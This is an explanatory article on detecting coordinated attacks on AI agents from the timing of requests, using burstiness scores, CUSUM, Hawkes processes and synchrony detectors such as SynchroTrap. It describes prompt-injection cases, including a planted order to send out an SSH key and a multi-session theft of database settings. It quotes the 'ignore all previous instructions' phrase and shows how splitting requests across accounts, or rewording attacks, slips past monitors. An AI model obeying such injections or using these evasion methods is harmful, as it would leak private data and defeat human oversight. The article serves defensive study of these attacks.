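# Timing and Bursts as Evidence of Coordinated Attacks on AI Agents

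## What is a coordinated attack on AI agents, and why look at its timing?

A coordinated attack on AI agents is an attack that one party spreads over many messages, accounts or sessions so that each piece looks harmless on its own. An AI agent is a language model that reads inputs, calls tools (a browser, a mailbox, a database, a command line) and acts over several steps with little supervision. Firms use agents to answer customers, review code and analyse data, and many have monitors, which are software or staff that watch an agent's inputs and actions for signs of attack. Most monitors read the text of the messages, but they could also look at when the messages arrive. A burst of requests, accounts that take turns, or evenly spaced messages may show that messages with nothing else in common are part of the same attack.

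### How attackers reach an agent

An agent gets its instructions from its operator and its user, but it also reads text from other sources, such as web pages, PDF files, emails, calendar invitations, database records and tool results. All of this reaches the model as natural language, and models cannot reliably tell instructions they should follow from instructions that merely appear in the text they read. Prompt injection exploits this weakness by placing text in an agent's input to make it follow the attacker's instructions. McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu (2025), in *Prompt Injection 2.0*, date the discovery to May 2022, when researchers at their own firm, Preamble, hijacked GPT-3 with little more than an order to ignore all previous instructions. Injection is direct when the attacker types the text to the agent as a user would, and indirect when the text arrives in a web page, an email or a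 tool result.

Criminals have begun selling tools for indirect prompt injection. According to Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, sellers on closed forums advertise generators for emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages that carry hidden instructions, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. One tool writes the instruction in white text on a white background. Another puts it in a meeting invitation, which appears in the victim's calendar before the victim accepts it, so any agent that summarises the day's appointments can read it. Proofpoint had not yet seen these techniques in regular or large-scale use, and suspects that criminals have little reason to switch while deceiving people still works so well. However, Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security firm Zscaler found live websites with hidden text meant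 to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

### Three forms of coordination

A source is any sender whose events a monitor can tell apart from those of other senders: an account, an API key (the credential a program uses to reach a model), a network address or a session. A campaign is a set of sources or sessions that one attacker controls. Campaigns against agents can look very different from one another.

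*Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a campaign inside a single firm. A software-engineering agent receives a code review with an embedded instruction to send out a private SSH key, a file that gives access to other machines. The agent's guardrail flags one suspicious tool call, slows the session down and closes the incident. Minutes later, a customer-support agent that belongs to another team receives a paraphrase of the same instruction, and a data-analysis agent receives a third version, so each team has a record of only one odd event.

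A campaign can also work through volume. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes how Google searched forums and comment sections for injections, drawing on a store of two to three billion crawled pages a month. Suppose that a shopping agent summarises product reviews, and that an attacker posts sixty short reviews from sixty accounts, all of which mention the same discount site in passing. None contains an order to the agent, so strictly speaking none is an injection, but the agent reads all sixty and reports what looks like a consensus.

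The third form targets the model behind the agents. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three AI laboratories of distilling its Claude models without permission, which means training their own weaker models on Claude's answers. The campaigns used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges, or roughly 700 per account. They targeted coding, tool use and reasoning, which make a model useful as an agent. Anthropic published an approximation of one prompt, a request to act as an expert data analyst and give well-reasoned insights. Any office worker might send such a request, but it became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts.

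The practice continued after that announcement. In a threat intelligence report that September, Anthropic (2026) again listed distillation among the misuse it had disrupted. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) describes one campaign from that report, which relayed almost 300,000 customer requests through 5,380 accounts.

### Why a filter can pass every piece

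A filter that judges one message at a time cannot detect an attack that is apparent only across several messages. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) gives the example of a supposed engineer who uses a company's agent over six sessions. The engineer first asks which data sources the agent can reach, then asks it to describe the configuration files, then has it read the database settings. In later sessions, the agent summarizes those settings, encodes the summary, and posts the encoded text to an outside address as part of some monitoring work. Every request has a plausible reason, so identifying the theft requires looking at the whole sequence.

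An agent's conversation usually resets between sessions, so something else has to connect the parts of an attack that spans several sessions. That link may be the agent's long-term memory, a shared file, a database row, or the attention of a human reviewer who has approved forty similar tickets. It may also be the attacker's own notes, as when someone asks hundreds of harmless questions about who reports to whom and combines the answers into an organisation chart.

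Even if the filter remembers each account's past requests, it can still miss a campaign spread over many accounts, as a formula from Khilar shows. Suppose each request in a campaign differs from ordinary requests by a small average amount ε, measured in standard deviations. After v requests from one account, the evidence against that account is about ε√v standard deviations, because the total shift grows in proportion to v while the random noise grows only as √v. If the attacker spreads n requests evenly over M accounts, the evidence against each one falls to about ε√(n/M). With ε = 0.1 and n = 10,000, a single account would reach 10 standard deviations, far above any sensible alarm threshold. Spread over 100 accounts, the same requests would put each account at 1, a level honest users often reach. The attacker needs only twelve accounts to keep each one below an alarm set at 3.

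A monitor that added up the right hundred accounts would still find the evidence at 10 standard deviations. But it needs a way to identify those accounts, and timing might provide one.

### What CSTM-Bench measured

Azarafrooz built a benchmark, CSTM-Bench (for Cross-Session Threat Memory), to test how well detectors handle attacks of this kind. Each of its 54 scenarios is a series of sessions with an agent that works under a short written policy, such as a customer-support agent that must never share credentials. In 26 scenarios, one attack is scattered among benign sessions. Another 14 contain only ordinary work. The last 14 are also harmless but are structured like an attack, with a long run of routine approvals that ends with one more request, or two half-instructions that go to agents working in parallel. The benchmark has about 1,100 sessions in all, and only 109 messages belong to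 an attack.

The scenarios come in two versions. For the second, Azarafrooz had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge each attack session separately, and had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, reword the user's side of each session that the judge flagged. The rewriter had to keep web addresses, file paths and tool names word for word. It was given the judge's objections and up to six attempts. After rewording, 90 of the 113 flagged sessions passed the judge, which then flagged no sessions in 12 of the 26 attacks.

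Three detectors ran on both versions, all with Claude Sonnet 4.6 making the decision. The first is the judge itself, which reads each session alone and raises an alarm if any session breaks the policy. The second reads the full log of a scenario at once. The third keeps a memory of at most 50 entries. It measures how far each message is from examples of text that follows the policy, stores the messages that stand out, merges the most similar entries when space runs short, and passes the memory to the model.

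| Detector | Attacks caught, original wording (of 26) | Attacks caught, reworded (of 26) | False alarms on ordinary work (of 14) | False alarms on attack-like benign work (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Full log | 23 | 13 | 0 | 7 |
| Memory of 50 entries | 25 | 19 | 0 | 3 |

The judge caught all 26 attacks in their original wording, but it also flagged nine of the fourteen harmless look-alikes. Its drop to 14 after the rewriting is partly built in, because the rewriter worked against that judge. The full-log detector's result is more informative, because the rewriter never saw that detector, yet it still caught ten fewer attacks. It caught five of the twelve rewritten attacks that the judge missed, but missed six that the judge caught. Length was not the obstacle, as the longest log filled less than 15% of the model's context window. Azarafrooz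 attributes the misses to dilution, meaning that a few odd messages in a long record of apparently authorised work look like noise.

The memory-based detector did best after rewording, but Azarafrooz warns that with so few scenarios, most of the differences between detectors could be due to chance. The data are also synthetic, and every detector used the same model with first-draft prompts. The memory-based detector had its own prompt, which may explain some of its lead.

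All three detectors used the content of messages and ignored their timing. The rewriter changed the wording of messages but not their timestamps. A real attacker could change both, but rewording a message doesn't change when it arrives, so the attacker would have to hide the timing separately. CSTM-Bench cannot show whether timing would have helped, because a script places the attack sessions among the benign ones (in a burst for two types of attack, evenly spread for four others). A timing detector that did well there would mostly be detecting the script's pattern.

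### Which timestamps exist, and who holds them

The company that serves the model has the fullest record. For each request, Khilar lists the key, the arrival time, when the model finished generating and when the last byte of the answer left the server. The end of the answer matters as much as the arrival, because many scripts wait for one answer before sending the next request. Outsiders rarely see both times. In WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, the user's messages carried no times, so Khilar had to estimate when each request started.

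A firm that runs several agents may route their traffic through a shared proxy, a gateway it also uses for logging and quotas. According to Park and colleagues, such a proxy shows when each session arrives and when the agent makes each tool call, along with the tool's name, whether the call succeeded and how much data came back. It does not show the model's inner workings. Neighbouring teams that don't share a proxy each have only the records of their own traffic.

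Providers and platforms also know when each account was created. *Inference-Layer Security* (2026) simulates campaigns in which attackers open their accounts in a cluster around the day the campaign starts. This clustering is assumed rather than observed in real attackers, but the assumption is reasonable and makes creation dates worth keeping. *Inference-Layer Security* also finds that distillation sessions overlap heavily with those of honest heavy users and that no single indicator is enough to tell them apart, so a monitor has to accumulate sessions over many days.

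Indirect injection makes timing harder to use as evidence. When an attacker plants instructions in a review, the site hosting it knows when the attacker posted it, but the firm whose agent reads it knows only when the agent did so. The user's request determines that time, so a pattern in the attacker's timing can be clear in the site's records and absent from the firm's.

### Chance, and two ways to score a detector

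Each timestamp marks an event, and the gap between one event and the next in a stream is called the inter-arrival time. To judge whether a set of gaps is suspicious, an analyst needs to know what gaps look like in normal activity. The usual reference is the Poisson process, in which events occur independently at a constant average rate. If the rate is λ events per minute, the chance that a gap lasts longer than t minutes is e^(−λt), and the average gap is 1/λ minutes. The number of events in any fixed window has a variance equal to its mean.

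Such a stream is more uneven than most people expect. If an account sends an average of six requests an hour at random, the mean gap is ten minutes, but about one gap in ten is shorter than a minute and one in twenty is longer than half an hour. Two or three requests in quick succession followed by a long silence is therefore normal for random timing. Real users depart from the Poisson process because they sleep, eat lunch and type in spurts. A departure therefore shows that a stream has some structure, but only a comparison with real past traffic can show whether that structure is unusual.

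Studies of detectors often report two measures, AUC and precision. AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Park and colleagues report an AUC of 0.82 for linking sessions by tool use and writing style, so a pair of sessions from one campaign outranks an unrelated pair about 82% of the time. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. On the original wording of CSTM-Bench, the session-by-session judge raised 26 correct alarms and 12 false ones, a precision of 68%, while the 50-entry memory reached 89%.

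Unlike AUC, precision depends heavily on how common attacks are. Nearly half the scenarios in CSTM-Bench contain an attack. Attacks are far rarer in live traffic, so a much larger share of the same detectors' alarms would be false.

### Linked does not mean malicious

Timing can show that sources are linked, but establishing whether the party behind them means harm requires separate evidence. As Khilar writes, "Timing shows that accounts share machinery, not why." The test traffic in that study included a legitimate company that spread one queue of jobs over ten of its own keys, and the detectors flagged it exactly as they flagged a campaign. Park and colleagues also separate linking sources from judging harm. They treat linking as its own task, which a proxy can perform even when no single session counts as unsafe.

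Evidence that messages share a source changes what their content means. A monitor has no reason to investigate sixty mild product reviews from sixty customers. But if their posting times show that one program sent all sixty, it becomes worth reading them together and checking who runs the program. An attacker may be using it to promote a discount site, or the shop may be using it to move old reviews to a new website.

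## How is a burst measured in a single stream of events?

The simplest measures of burstiness use only the gaps between events in one stream, such as one account's requests or one agent's tool calls. Let μ be the mean gap and σ the standard deviation of the gaps, which shows how far they typically lie from the mean. The ratio r = σ/μ is called the coefficient of variation. A clock ticks at equal intervals, so r = 0. In a Poisson process, the standard deviation of the gaps equals their mean, so r = 1. When long silences separate clusters of closely spaced events, r rises above 1.

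Goh and Barabási (2008), in *Burstiness and memory in complex systems*, turned r into a score between −1 and 1, the burstiness parameter:

B = (r − 1)/(r + 1)

A clock scores −1, a Poisson process scores 0, and the score approaches 1 as bursts become more extreme. Healthy heartbeats scored −0.69 and the spacing of letters in *David Copperfield* scored close to 0, while emails, phone calls and library loans had high scores. *Measuring and Modeling Bursty Human Phenomena* (Karsai and Jo, 2024) gives a score of 0.91 for one of the most active editors of the English Wikipedia, who made about 1.1 million edits.

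Because r is a ratio, an account that sends ten requests a day can have the same B as one that sends ten thousand. This helps when comparing accounts, but B also stays the same if an attacker triples an account's pace and keeps its rhythm. A score of 0 doesn't prove that a stream is random, because, as Goh and Barabási point out, gaps with a quite different distribution can also have a standard deviation equal to their mean.

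### Short sessions and the ceiling on B

Suppose an agent makes five tool calls two seconds apart, waits almost ten minutes for its user to approve the next step, and then makes a sixth call. The gaps are 2, 2, 2, 2 and 592 seconds. Their mean is 120 and their standard deviation is 236, so r = 1.97 and B = 0.33.

That value of B is close to the highest that five gaps can reach, even though the scale runs to 1. The most uneven way to divide ten minutes into five gaps is to make four of them zero and the fifth 600 seconds. The mean is still 120 seconds, the variance is (4 × 120² + 480²)/5 = 57,600, and the standard deviation is 240. So r = 2 and B = 1/3, which is the maximum for five gaps.

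With n gaps, r can be at most √(n − 1), as Kim and Jo (2016), in *Measuring burstiness for finite event sequences*, show. The ceiling was plain in their data on about 5.5 million Twitter accounts, where accounts with few tweets never got high scores. Short streams also shift the middle of the scale. Five gaps with random timing have an r of about √(4/6) = 0.82 instead of 1, because such a small sample seldom includes one of the rare long gaps. Kim and Jo therefore propose a corrected score:

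A = (√(n+1) · r − √(n−1)) / ((√(n+1) − 2) · r + √(n−1))

A perfectly regular stream still scores −1, but typical random timing now scores 0 for any n, and the burstiest possible stream scores 1. For the agent's session, with n = 5 and r = 1.97, the result is about 0.98. Because n is the number of gaps, entering 6, the number of tool calls, would wrongly give 0.85. The standard deviation must also be calculated by dividing by n. Many programs divide by n − 1, which would give 1.13, above the maximum of 1.

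The correction matters for AI agents because a session may contain only a handful of messages or tool calls. If a monitor raises an alarm whenever B exceeds 0.5, it can never flag a session with ten gaps or fewer, however sharp the burst. The corrected score removes this limit, but a short session still provides little data. Even when timing is random, about 4% of sessions with five gaps have one gap that fills at least 70% of the total time, and all of those have a corrected score of 0.41 or more. A provider with a million such sessions would find about 40,000 with a gap that long. Kim and Jo present their score as a descriptive measure and leave its margin of error to later work.

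A value as high as the 0.98 in the example would almost never occur by chance, so the burst is real. But a user caused it by taking ten minutes to approve a step.

### Whether short gaps follow short gaps

B depends on the sizes of the gaps but not on their order. Goh and Barabási showed this by rearranging the gaps of a random stream so that short gaps tended to follow short ones. The result looked bursty, yet B stayed the same. To measure the difference, they defined the memory coefficient M, the correlation between each gap and the next. M was 0.02 in the original stream, 0.90 in the rearranged one, and −0.74 in a third version where long and short gaps tended to alternate.

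For human activities such as email and phone calls, Goh and Barabási found a high B but an M near zero. This seems to mean that the gaps between people's actions vary enormously, but that one short gap is almost no help in predicting the next.

Another measure is the number of events in each burst. An analyst chooses a time window, say five minutes, and puts two consecutive events in the same burst if the gap between them is no longer than the window. If the gaps are independent, a burst has the same chance q of continuing after every event, so the share of bursts with at least b events is q^(b−1), which falls exponentially as b grows. In many real streams, the number of bursts of size b falls more slowly, in proportion to b^(−β). *Bursty time series analysis for temporal networks* (Jo and Hiraoka, 2019) lists β values of about 2.5 for earthquakes in Japan, 2.8 to 3.0 for Wikipedia edits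 and about 4 for mobile phone calls. A smaller β means more large bursts, but even a β of 4 gives far more of them than independent gaps would.

The two findings appear to conflict, but Jo and Hiraoka (2018), in *Limits of memory coefficient in measuring correlated bursts*, show that both can be true. For bursts found with a single time window, they derive the approximation

M ≈ (b̄ · Q₁ − 1) · ((μ − τ₀)/σ)²

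where b̄ is the average burst size, Q₁ is the share of "bursts" that consist of one event, and τ₀ is the average gap inside a burst. With β = 4, about 92% of bursts are single events and the average size is 1.11, so the first factor is only 0.026. The second factor is below 1 in any stream with r above 1, so M must be below 0.03. Yet about one burst in 2,800 has ten or more events. If the gaps were independent and the average burst size were the same, it would be about one in a billion.

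M does not detect these long bursts because a few huge gaps dominate the standard deviation. For the Wikipedia editor, the standard deviation σ is about 22 times the mean μ. Even a gap of zero is therefore less than a twentieth of a standard deviation below the mean, so a long run of short gaps barely affects the correlation. The editor's M was 0.017, although the burst sizes followed a power law.

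An analyst who wants to know whether a stream has long bursts should therefore count burst sizes instead of relying on M. How strongly human bursts are correlated is still disputed, since Jo and Hiraoka also cite a study of individual phone users whose burst sizes matched what independent gaps would produce.

### Finding a burst in a log

B, M and burst sizes describe a whole stream, but an investigator also needs to know when a burst began. The obvious method, looking for gaps below some limit, produces many spurious short bursts and breaks long ones into pieces, because real streams keep alternating between flurries and pauses. Kleinberg ran into this problem while trying to organise a large archive of personal email, and *Bursty and Hierarchical Structure in Streams* (2002) proposes a method that tolerates brief interruptions.

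In its simplest form, the method assumes that a source is always in one of two states. Events arrive at random at a low average rate in the slow state and at a higher rate in the fast state. Between events the source switches state with a small probability p. An analyst sees only the gaps and has to work out the most likely sequence of states, which is the one with the lowest total cost:

cost = (number of switches) × ln((1 − p)/p) + the sum over all gaps of (αx − ln α)

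Here x is the length of a gap and α is the rate in the state assigned to it. The sum is low when the states match the gaps, and the penalty for switching prevents a change of state at every short gap. Dynamic programming, a standard technique, finds the sequence of states with the lowest total without trying every sequence.

Suppose that an account normally sends one request every ten minutes on average, that a burst means one a minute, and that p = 0.05. Each switch between states adds a penalty of ln 19, or 2.94. A gap of x minutes adds 0.1x + 2.30 in the slow state and x in the fast state, so the fast state has the lower penalty for gaps shorter than about two and a half minutes. For a half-minute gap, the penalty is 1.85 lower. Going into the fast state and back out adds 5.89, so three half-minute gaps in a row, which save 5.56, don't count as a burst, but four, which save 7.41, do. If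 a four-minute pause follows and the short gaps then resume, the burst continues, because staying in the fast state through the pause adds only 1.30 more than the slow state would, much less than the penalty for switching out and back in. In *kleinberg {bursts}*, the manual page for software that implements the method, Binder dates the start of a burst to the event before the change of state, so that the burst includes its first short gap.

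Kleinberg's full version has many states, each s times as fast as the one below it. Moving up adds a penalty of γ ln n per level, where n is the number of gaps, and moving down adds none. A long, mild burst can then contain shorter, more intense ones. *Malware in the Future?* (2017) applies this version to cyber events that security analysts had detected, and finds bursts in 36 of 366 weeks. The number of bursts found depends heavily on the settings. *Self-organization on social media* (2014) uses s = 2 and γ = 1 on tweets and warns that doubling the rate at each level can yield a very large number of bursts, some of them brief noise. *Discovering bursts revisited* (2019) gives algorithms that choose the rates from the data, which helps when an analyst doesn't know in advance how fast a burst will be.

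*Tracking Triadic Cardinality Distributions for Burst Detection in Social Activity Streams* (2014) also criticises models of this family for assuming that messages arrive as a Poisson process and that there are no spammers or bots. This is a serious limitation for a monitor looking for automated attacks. In the example above, a script that sends a request exactly once a minute and a person in a hurry would both count as bursts. Telling them apart requires a separate check of how regular the gaps between requests are, and B is suitable for this.

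### Catching a burst as it happens

Kleinberg's method works on a finished log, and later events can change how it labels earlier ones. A live monitor has to decide after each request whether to raise an alarm. The standard tool for this is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which E. S. Page published in 1954. It keeps a running score W and updates it after each observation:

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ℓₙ)

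The term ℓₙ is the log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of the new observation's probability during a burst divided by its probability in normal operation. It is positive when the observation is more probable during a burst and negative when it is less probable. The monitor raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold h. Because W cannot fall below zero, months of calm traffic don't build up a negative total that would delay the detection of a later burst.

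With the same two rates as before, a gap of x minutes contributes ℓ = 2.30 − 0.9x. A ten-minute gap subtracts 6.70, which usually returns the score to zero, and a half-minute gap adds 1.85. Three half-minute gaps in a row raise the score from zero to 5.56. If the threshold is 5, the alarm goes off at that point, ninety seconds into the burst.

A lower threshold detects bursts sooner but raises more false alarms. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a simulated stream whose mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after observation 500, too little to notice by eye. CUSUM detected the change 60 observations later with a threshold of 2, but would have raised a false alarm at observation 112 with a threshold of 1.

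They also give a formula for the trade-off. If false alarms occur on average once every N observations, the average delay is roughly ln(N)/D, where D is the average amount each observation adds to the sum after the change. The approximation improves as false alarms become rarer. In the account example, D is 1.40, so one false alarm per thousand requests means a delay of about five requests, and one per million means about ten. Waiting for only about five more requests therefore cuts false alarms a thousandfold, and a monitor that watches many accounts needs that reduction. At one request every ten minutes, an account takes about a week to make a thousand requests, so a monitor watching 10,000 such accounts would face around 10,000 false alarms a week at a rate of one per thousand requests.

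CUSUM is close to optimal when both the normal and the changed distribution are known. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues, 2025) traces the theory from Page to George Moustakides's 1986 proof that no other method has a shorter worst-case delay for a given rate of false alarms. That proof applies to independent observations. Tze Leung Lai later extended approximate versions of the theory to observations that may depend on earlier ones.

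Neither distribution is known exactly for agent traffic. The attacker chooses the pace of the attack, and a burst only slightly faster than normal traffic makes D small and the delay long. Normal traffic is also burstier than a Poisson process, so a threshold taken from the formula will raise more false alarms than the formula predicts. It is safer to set the threshold by running the detector on past traffic and counting its alarms.

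### How one harmless request sets off many

Kleinberg's model and CUSUM both treat a burst as a change in the pace of a source, and neither explains what caused it. A Hawkes process, named after the statistician Alan Hawkes, who introduced it in 1971, includes a cause, because each event temporarily makes further events more likely. Seismologists use such processes to model earthquakes and their aftershocks. Laub, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Hawkes Models And Their Applications*, write the rate of events at time t as

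rate(t) = λ + the sum over all earlier events of g(t − Tᵢ)

where λ is a constant background rate, Tᵢ is the time of an earlier event, and g shows how much that event still raises the rate after the time that has passed. Usually g jumps up at the event and then decays exponentially.

The same process can be described as a family tree. Some events, the "immigrants", arrive independently at the background rate. Every event, immigrant or not, triggers a random number of others, η on average. An immigrant therefore has an average of η children, η² grandchildren and so on, for a total of η/(1 − η) descendants. This total is finite only if η is below 1; otherwise the activity never settles to a steady average.

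Suppose that each request to an agent leads on average to 0.8 further events, such as a follow-up question, a tool call or a retry after an error. An independent request then starts a cluster of five events on average, including itself, but about 45% of these requests trigger nothing, while about 5% start a cluster of twenty or more. Four out of five events in the log are reactions to earlier ones. No attacker is involved, and the request that starts a cluster of twenty may be no different from one that triggers nothing.

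A monitor can fit a Hawkes process to past traffic and check whether a new burst is larger than the fitted model predicts. Laub and colleagues note that when g decays exponentially, the time needed to compute the likelihood grows only in proportion to the number of events, so the method is practical for long logs. However, a burst of the expected size can still come from an attack. An injected instruction that makes an agent call one tool after another produces a cluster that starts with a single event, and this cluster may look much like the one that follows a legitimate request for a long piece of work.

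### Why people act in bursts

Most human activity is bursty even without agents, and Karsai and Jo describe three kinds of explanation. One is that people rank their tasks. Someone who always does the most urgent task first will finish most tasks soon after they arrive, while a few unimportant ones wait for a very long time. When tasks arrive almost as fast as the person can complete them, the probability of a waiting time w falls roughly as w^(−3/2), which matches records of letter writing. This model describes how long a task waits, though, rather than the gap between one action and the next. Albert-László Barabási, who proposed an early version, argued that the two could follow the same law, but Goh and Barabási left such models off their 2008 chart of B and M because of this difference.

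The second explanation is memory. Either recent activity makes more activity likely, as in a Hawkes process, or a person becomes more likely to stay inactive the longer they have been inactive.

The third relies on daily and weekly routines. In one model of email, people start active spells at random, at a rate that depends on the hour and the day of the week. During each spell, they send several messages at a steady average rate. The model closely reproduces the bursts in real email records without assuming that people rank tasks or that the process has long memory. It needs only sleep, weekends and the habit of answering several messages in one sitting.

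The right comparison for a burst depends on which explanation is correct. If the calendar accounts for most of the bursts, a monitor should compare Monday at nine with other Mondays at nine, because using the weekly average will raise false alarms every Monday morning. If memory matters more, the monitor also needs to allow for what the account did in the previous few minutes.

Records of attacks can also be bursty for reasons unrelated to the attackers' timing. *Burstiness of Intrusion Detection Process* (2017) models malware building up in a network while no one has a technique for detecting it. Once defenders have a technique, they discover many infections in a short time, so the log shows a burst of alerts even if the infections occurred over months.

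Burstiness alone is therefore not a sign of an attack. A burst deserves more attention if it is unusual for that account at that hour, or if seemingly unrelated accounts have bursts at the same time. Detecting simultaneous bursts requires comparing the streams of several accounts.

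## How can a monitor tell that separate sources are acting together?

Synchrony means that separate sources act at the same moments more often than they would by chance. To detect it, a monitor counts how often one source's events fall close to another's and compares that count with what two unrelated sources would produce. Counting is easy, but estimating the baseline is much harder, because unrelated sources can still act at the same time when they keep the same office hours, follow the same news or run the same software.

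### Coincidences between two unrelated accounts

Suppose that accounts A and B each send ten requests an hour, at random and around the clock. A monitor records a coincidence whenever a request from B arrives within five seconds of one from A, before or after. Each request from A therefore has a ten-second window around it. B sends 10 requests in 3,600 seconds, so an average of 0.028 requests fall in any one window. A sends 240 requests a day, which makes 240 × 0.028 = 6.7 coincidences a day. For any two sources that send n₁ and n₂ events in a period of length T,

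expected coincidences = 2δ · n₁ · n₂ / T

where δ is the largest time difference that counts as a match. Because the two volumes multiply, busy accounts coincide constantly. At 100 requests an hour each, A and B would have 667 coincidences a day, so a fixed limit on the number of coincidences would mostly pick out heavy users.

Now suppose that both accounts send their 240 requests within the same eight-hour working day. T falls from 24 hours to 8, and the expected number of coincidences rises to 20, even though nothing connects the accounts except their working hours. If the monitor still used 24 hours for T, 20 coincidences would look like strong evidence of a link. Chance coincidences roughly follow a Poisson distribution, and with a mean of 6.7, a count of 20 or more occurs only about once in 44,000 cases.

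A suspiciously low count of times when accounts are active together can also be evidence of coordination. Accounts that take turns because they share a fixed number of workers are active together less often than would be expected by chance.

### Fifty million pairs

A monitor usually has to look for connections among thousands of accounts. Ten thousand accounts form about 50 million pairs (10,000 × 9,999 / 2). A coincidence that occurs in one of every 44,000 pairs will occur in more than 1,100 of them, even if every account is independent and active around the clock.

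A stricter limit cannot make up for a wrong estimate of how many coincidences chance produces. At 26 coincidences, the monitor can expect fewer than one false match among all 50 million pairs if the accounts are active around the clock. But if they all keep the same office hours, about one unrelated pair in nine reaches 26, which makes more than five million false matches.

Comparing fewer pairs also helps. If the monitor first sorts the 10,000 accounts into 100 equal groups by something a campaign's accounts would have to share, such as a network address or a target, only 495,000 pairs remain. The monitor can also require matches on several occasions. If two strangers have a 1 in 50 chance of matching once, they have a 1 in 312 million chance of matching on five independent occasions. That figure doesn't apply to strangers with a common interest, because their matches aren't independent.

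Matches from a campaign also cluster more than chance matches do. In the round-the-clock example, the 1,100 chance matches are scattered over 10,000 accounts and mostly form isolated pairs. A hundred accounts under one controller can produce up to 4,950 matches, all among themselves. Most detectors therefore look for large clusters of matching accounts and give little weight to single pairs.

### Surrogate data

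The formula above assumes a steady rate, which real accounts don't have. An analyst can instead use surrogate data, which are copies of the real streams altered to destroy any link between the sources while keeping their other features. Counting the coincidences in a thousand of these copies shows how large the count gets by chance.

The result depends on which features the copies keep. For the two office accounts with 20 coincidences in a day, here is how often three kinds of surrogate would have at least as many:

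| How the analyst alters one of the streams | What the copy keeps | Share of copies with 20 or more coincidences |
|---|---|---|
| Draws new random times over the whole day | Number of events | 1 in 44,000 |
| Rotates the stream around the clock by a random amount | Number of events, gaps and bursts | 1 in 17 |
| Shifts the stream by one or more whole days | All of these and the time of day | 1 in 2 |

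The two accounts look almost certainly coordinated when compared with the first surrogate but entirely ordinary when compared with the third. The third result is correct here because the accounts have only their office hours in common.

A monitor can wrongly link accounts if it compares their real activity with copies in which one account's events are shifted by a day. If a service fails and hundreds of programs reconnect the moment it comes back, the shift separates one account's reconnection from everyone else's. The shifted copies then contain fewer coincidences than the real data, and the monitor flags accounts whose only link is the outage. To avoid this, an analyst can shuffle the events among all the accounts that were active in the same minute, which preserves the surge. But if a campaign sent most of that minute's traffic, shuffling preserves the campaign's surge too, and the campaign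 looks normal.

Adding jitter, a small random delay, to each event can produce false links between sources. A few minutes of jitter preserves the daily rhythm and removes only precise matches. Two unrelated programs that both start on the hour will coincide at 10:00:00 in the real data but seldom in the jittered copies, so they look linked.

The number of pairs also limits what surrogates can show. With 999 surrogates, the smallest probability an analyst can measure is 1 in 1,000, which is of little use for 50 million comparisons. It is more practical to run the whole detector on each surrogate and count the pairs it flags. If it flags 900 pairs in the real data and an average of 90 per surrogate, about a tenth of the 900 are probably due to chance.

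### Lockstep on Facebook

The largest tests of these ideas took place on social networks, where sellers use groups of accounts to supply followers, reviews and "Likes" in bulk. Facebook's engineers relied mainly on shared targets and large groups, and set their thresholds by what worked on live traffic.

A Facebook user can Like a Page only once, so anyone who sells Likes needs many accounts and has to reuse them for many customers. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) defines lockstep behaviour as at least n users all Liking the same m Pages, with the Likes for each Page falling inside a fixed time window. Each Page has its own window, so the group can Like one Page in January and the next in July and still meet the definition. A looser version lets each user miss a small share of the Pages.

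No known method finds all such groups exactly in a reasonable time, so CopyCatch starts from a randomly chosen Like and collects the users who Liked the same Page at about the same time. It then finds the other Pages that these users Liked together, adjusts the time windows and collects the users again. The group usually stops changing after a few rounds. CopyCatch runs many of these searches in parallel from different starting points.

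Beutel and colleagues ran the search twenty times on 3.3 billion Likes. After the eleventh run, only about 13% of the users caught in each run were new, which suggests that the algorithm had found most of the groups that fit the definition. Nobody can tell whether a particular Like was sincere, so to check whether these users had done anything wrong, Facebook investigated 22 randomly chosen clusters by hand. It traced all 22 to deception. Five clusters consisted of fake accounts. In thirteen others, malicious browser extensions had produced the Likes, so the accounts probably belonged to real people who didn't know about it.

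The team also planted attacks in an artificial network with 410 million links. One run caught nearly all the attackers in the larger attacks but few in attacks that only just met the definition, and it flagged no innocent users. The lack of false alarms is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the network was generated by a mathematical rule and had no fan clubs or breaking news to make innocent users act together.

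CopyCatch handles only actions that a user can take once. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, describe a more general system, SynchroTrap, which also covers logins and photo uploads. They borrowed part of the idea from botnet detectors, which look for infected computers that respond to commands in a similar way. SynchroTrap matches two actions if they involve the same object, such as a network address or a target account, and occur within a set time of each other, for example an hour. It then measures how similar two accounts are over a week:

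similarity = matched actions / (actions of the first + actions of the second − matched actions)

If one account uploads 30 photos, another uploads 40, and 28 of these match, the similarity is 28/42, or 0.67. SynchroTrap links every pair above a threshold and treats each connected set of accounts as a cluster. Two accounts can therefore share a cluster without resembling each other, as long as a chain of similar accounts connects them. This suits loosely organised campaigns, but a single mistaken link can join an innocent group to a malicious one. Facebook discarded clusters of fewer than 200 accounts because it had found from experience that almost all accounts in larger clusters were malicious.

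In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns on Facebook and Instagram, involving more than two million accounts in total. Facebook's security staff inspected random samples of these accounts and confirmed more than 99% as malicious. Facebook's other defences had missed about 1.9 million of the accounts. Inspecting flagged accounts measures precision, but it cannot show how many campaigns SynchroTrap missed. SynchroTrap was certain to miss small campaigns because it excluded those with fewer than 200 accounts.

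Cao and colleagues suggest that attackers act together for financial reasons. Attackers rent machines by the hour, so spreading the work out would cost more. It would also bring in less, because customers often want a certain number of followers by a certain date.

### Matching whole rhythms

Facebook could see which Page or address two accounts had in common. Two detectors built for Twitter compare the rhythm of accounts directly.

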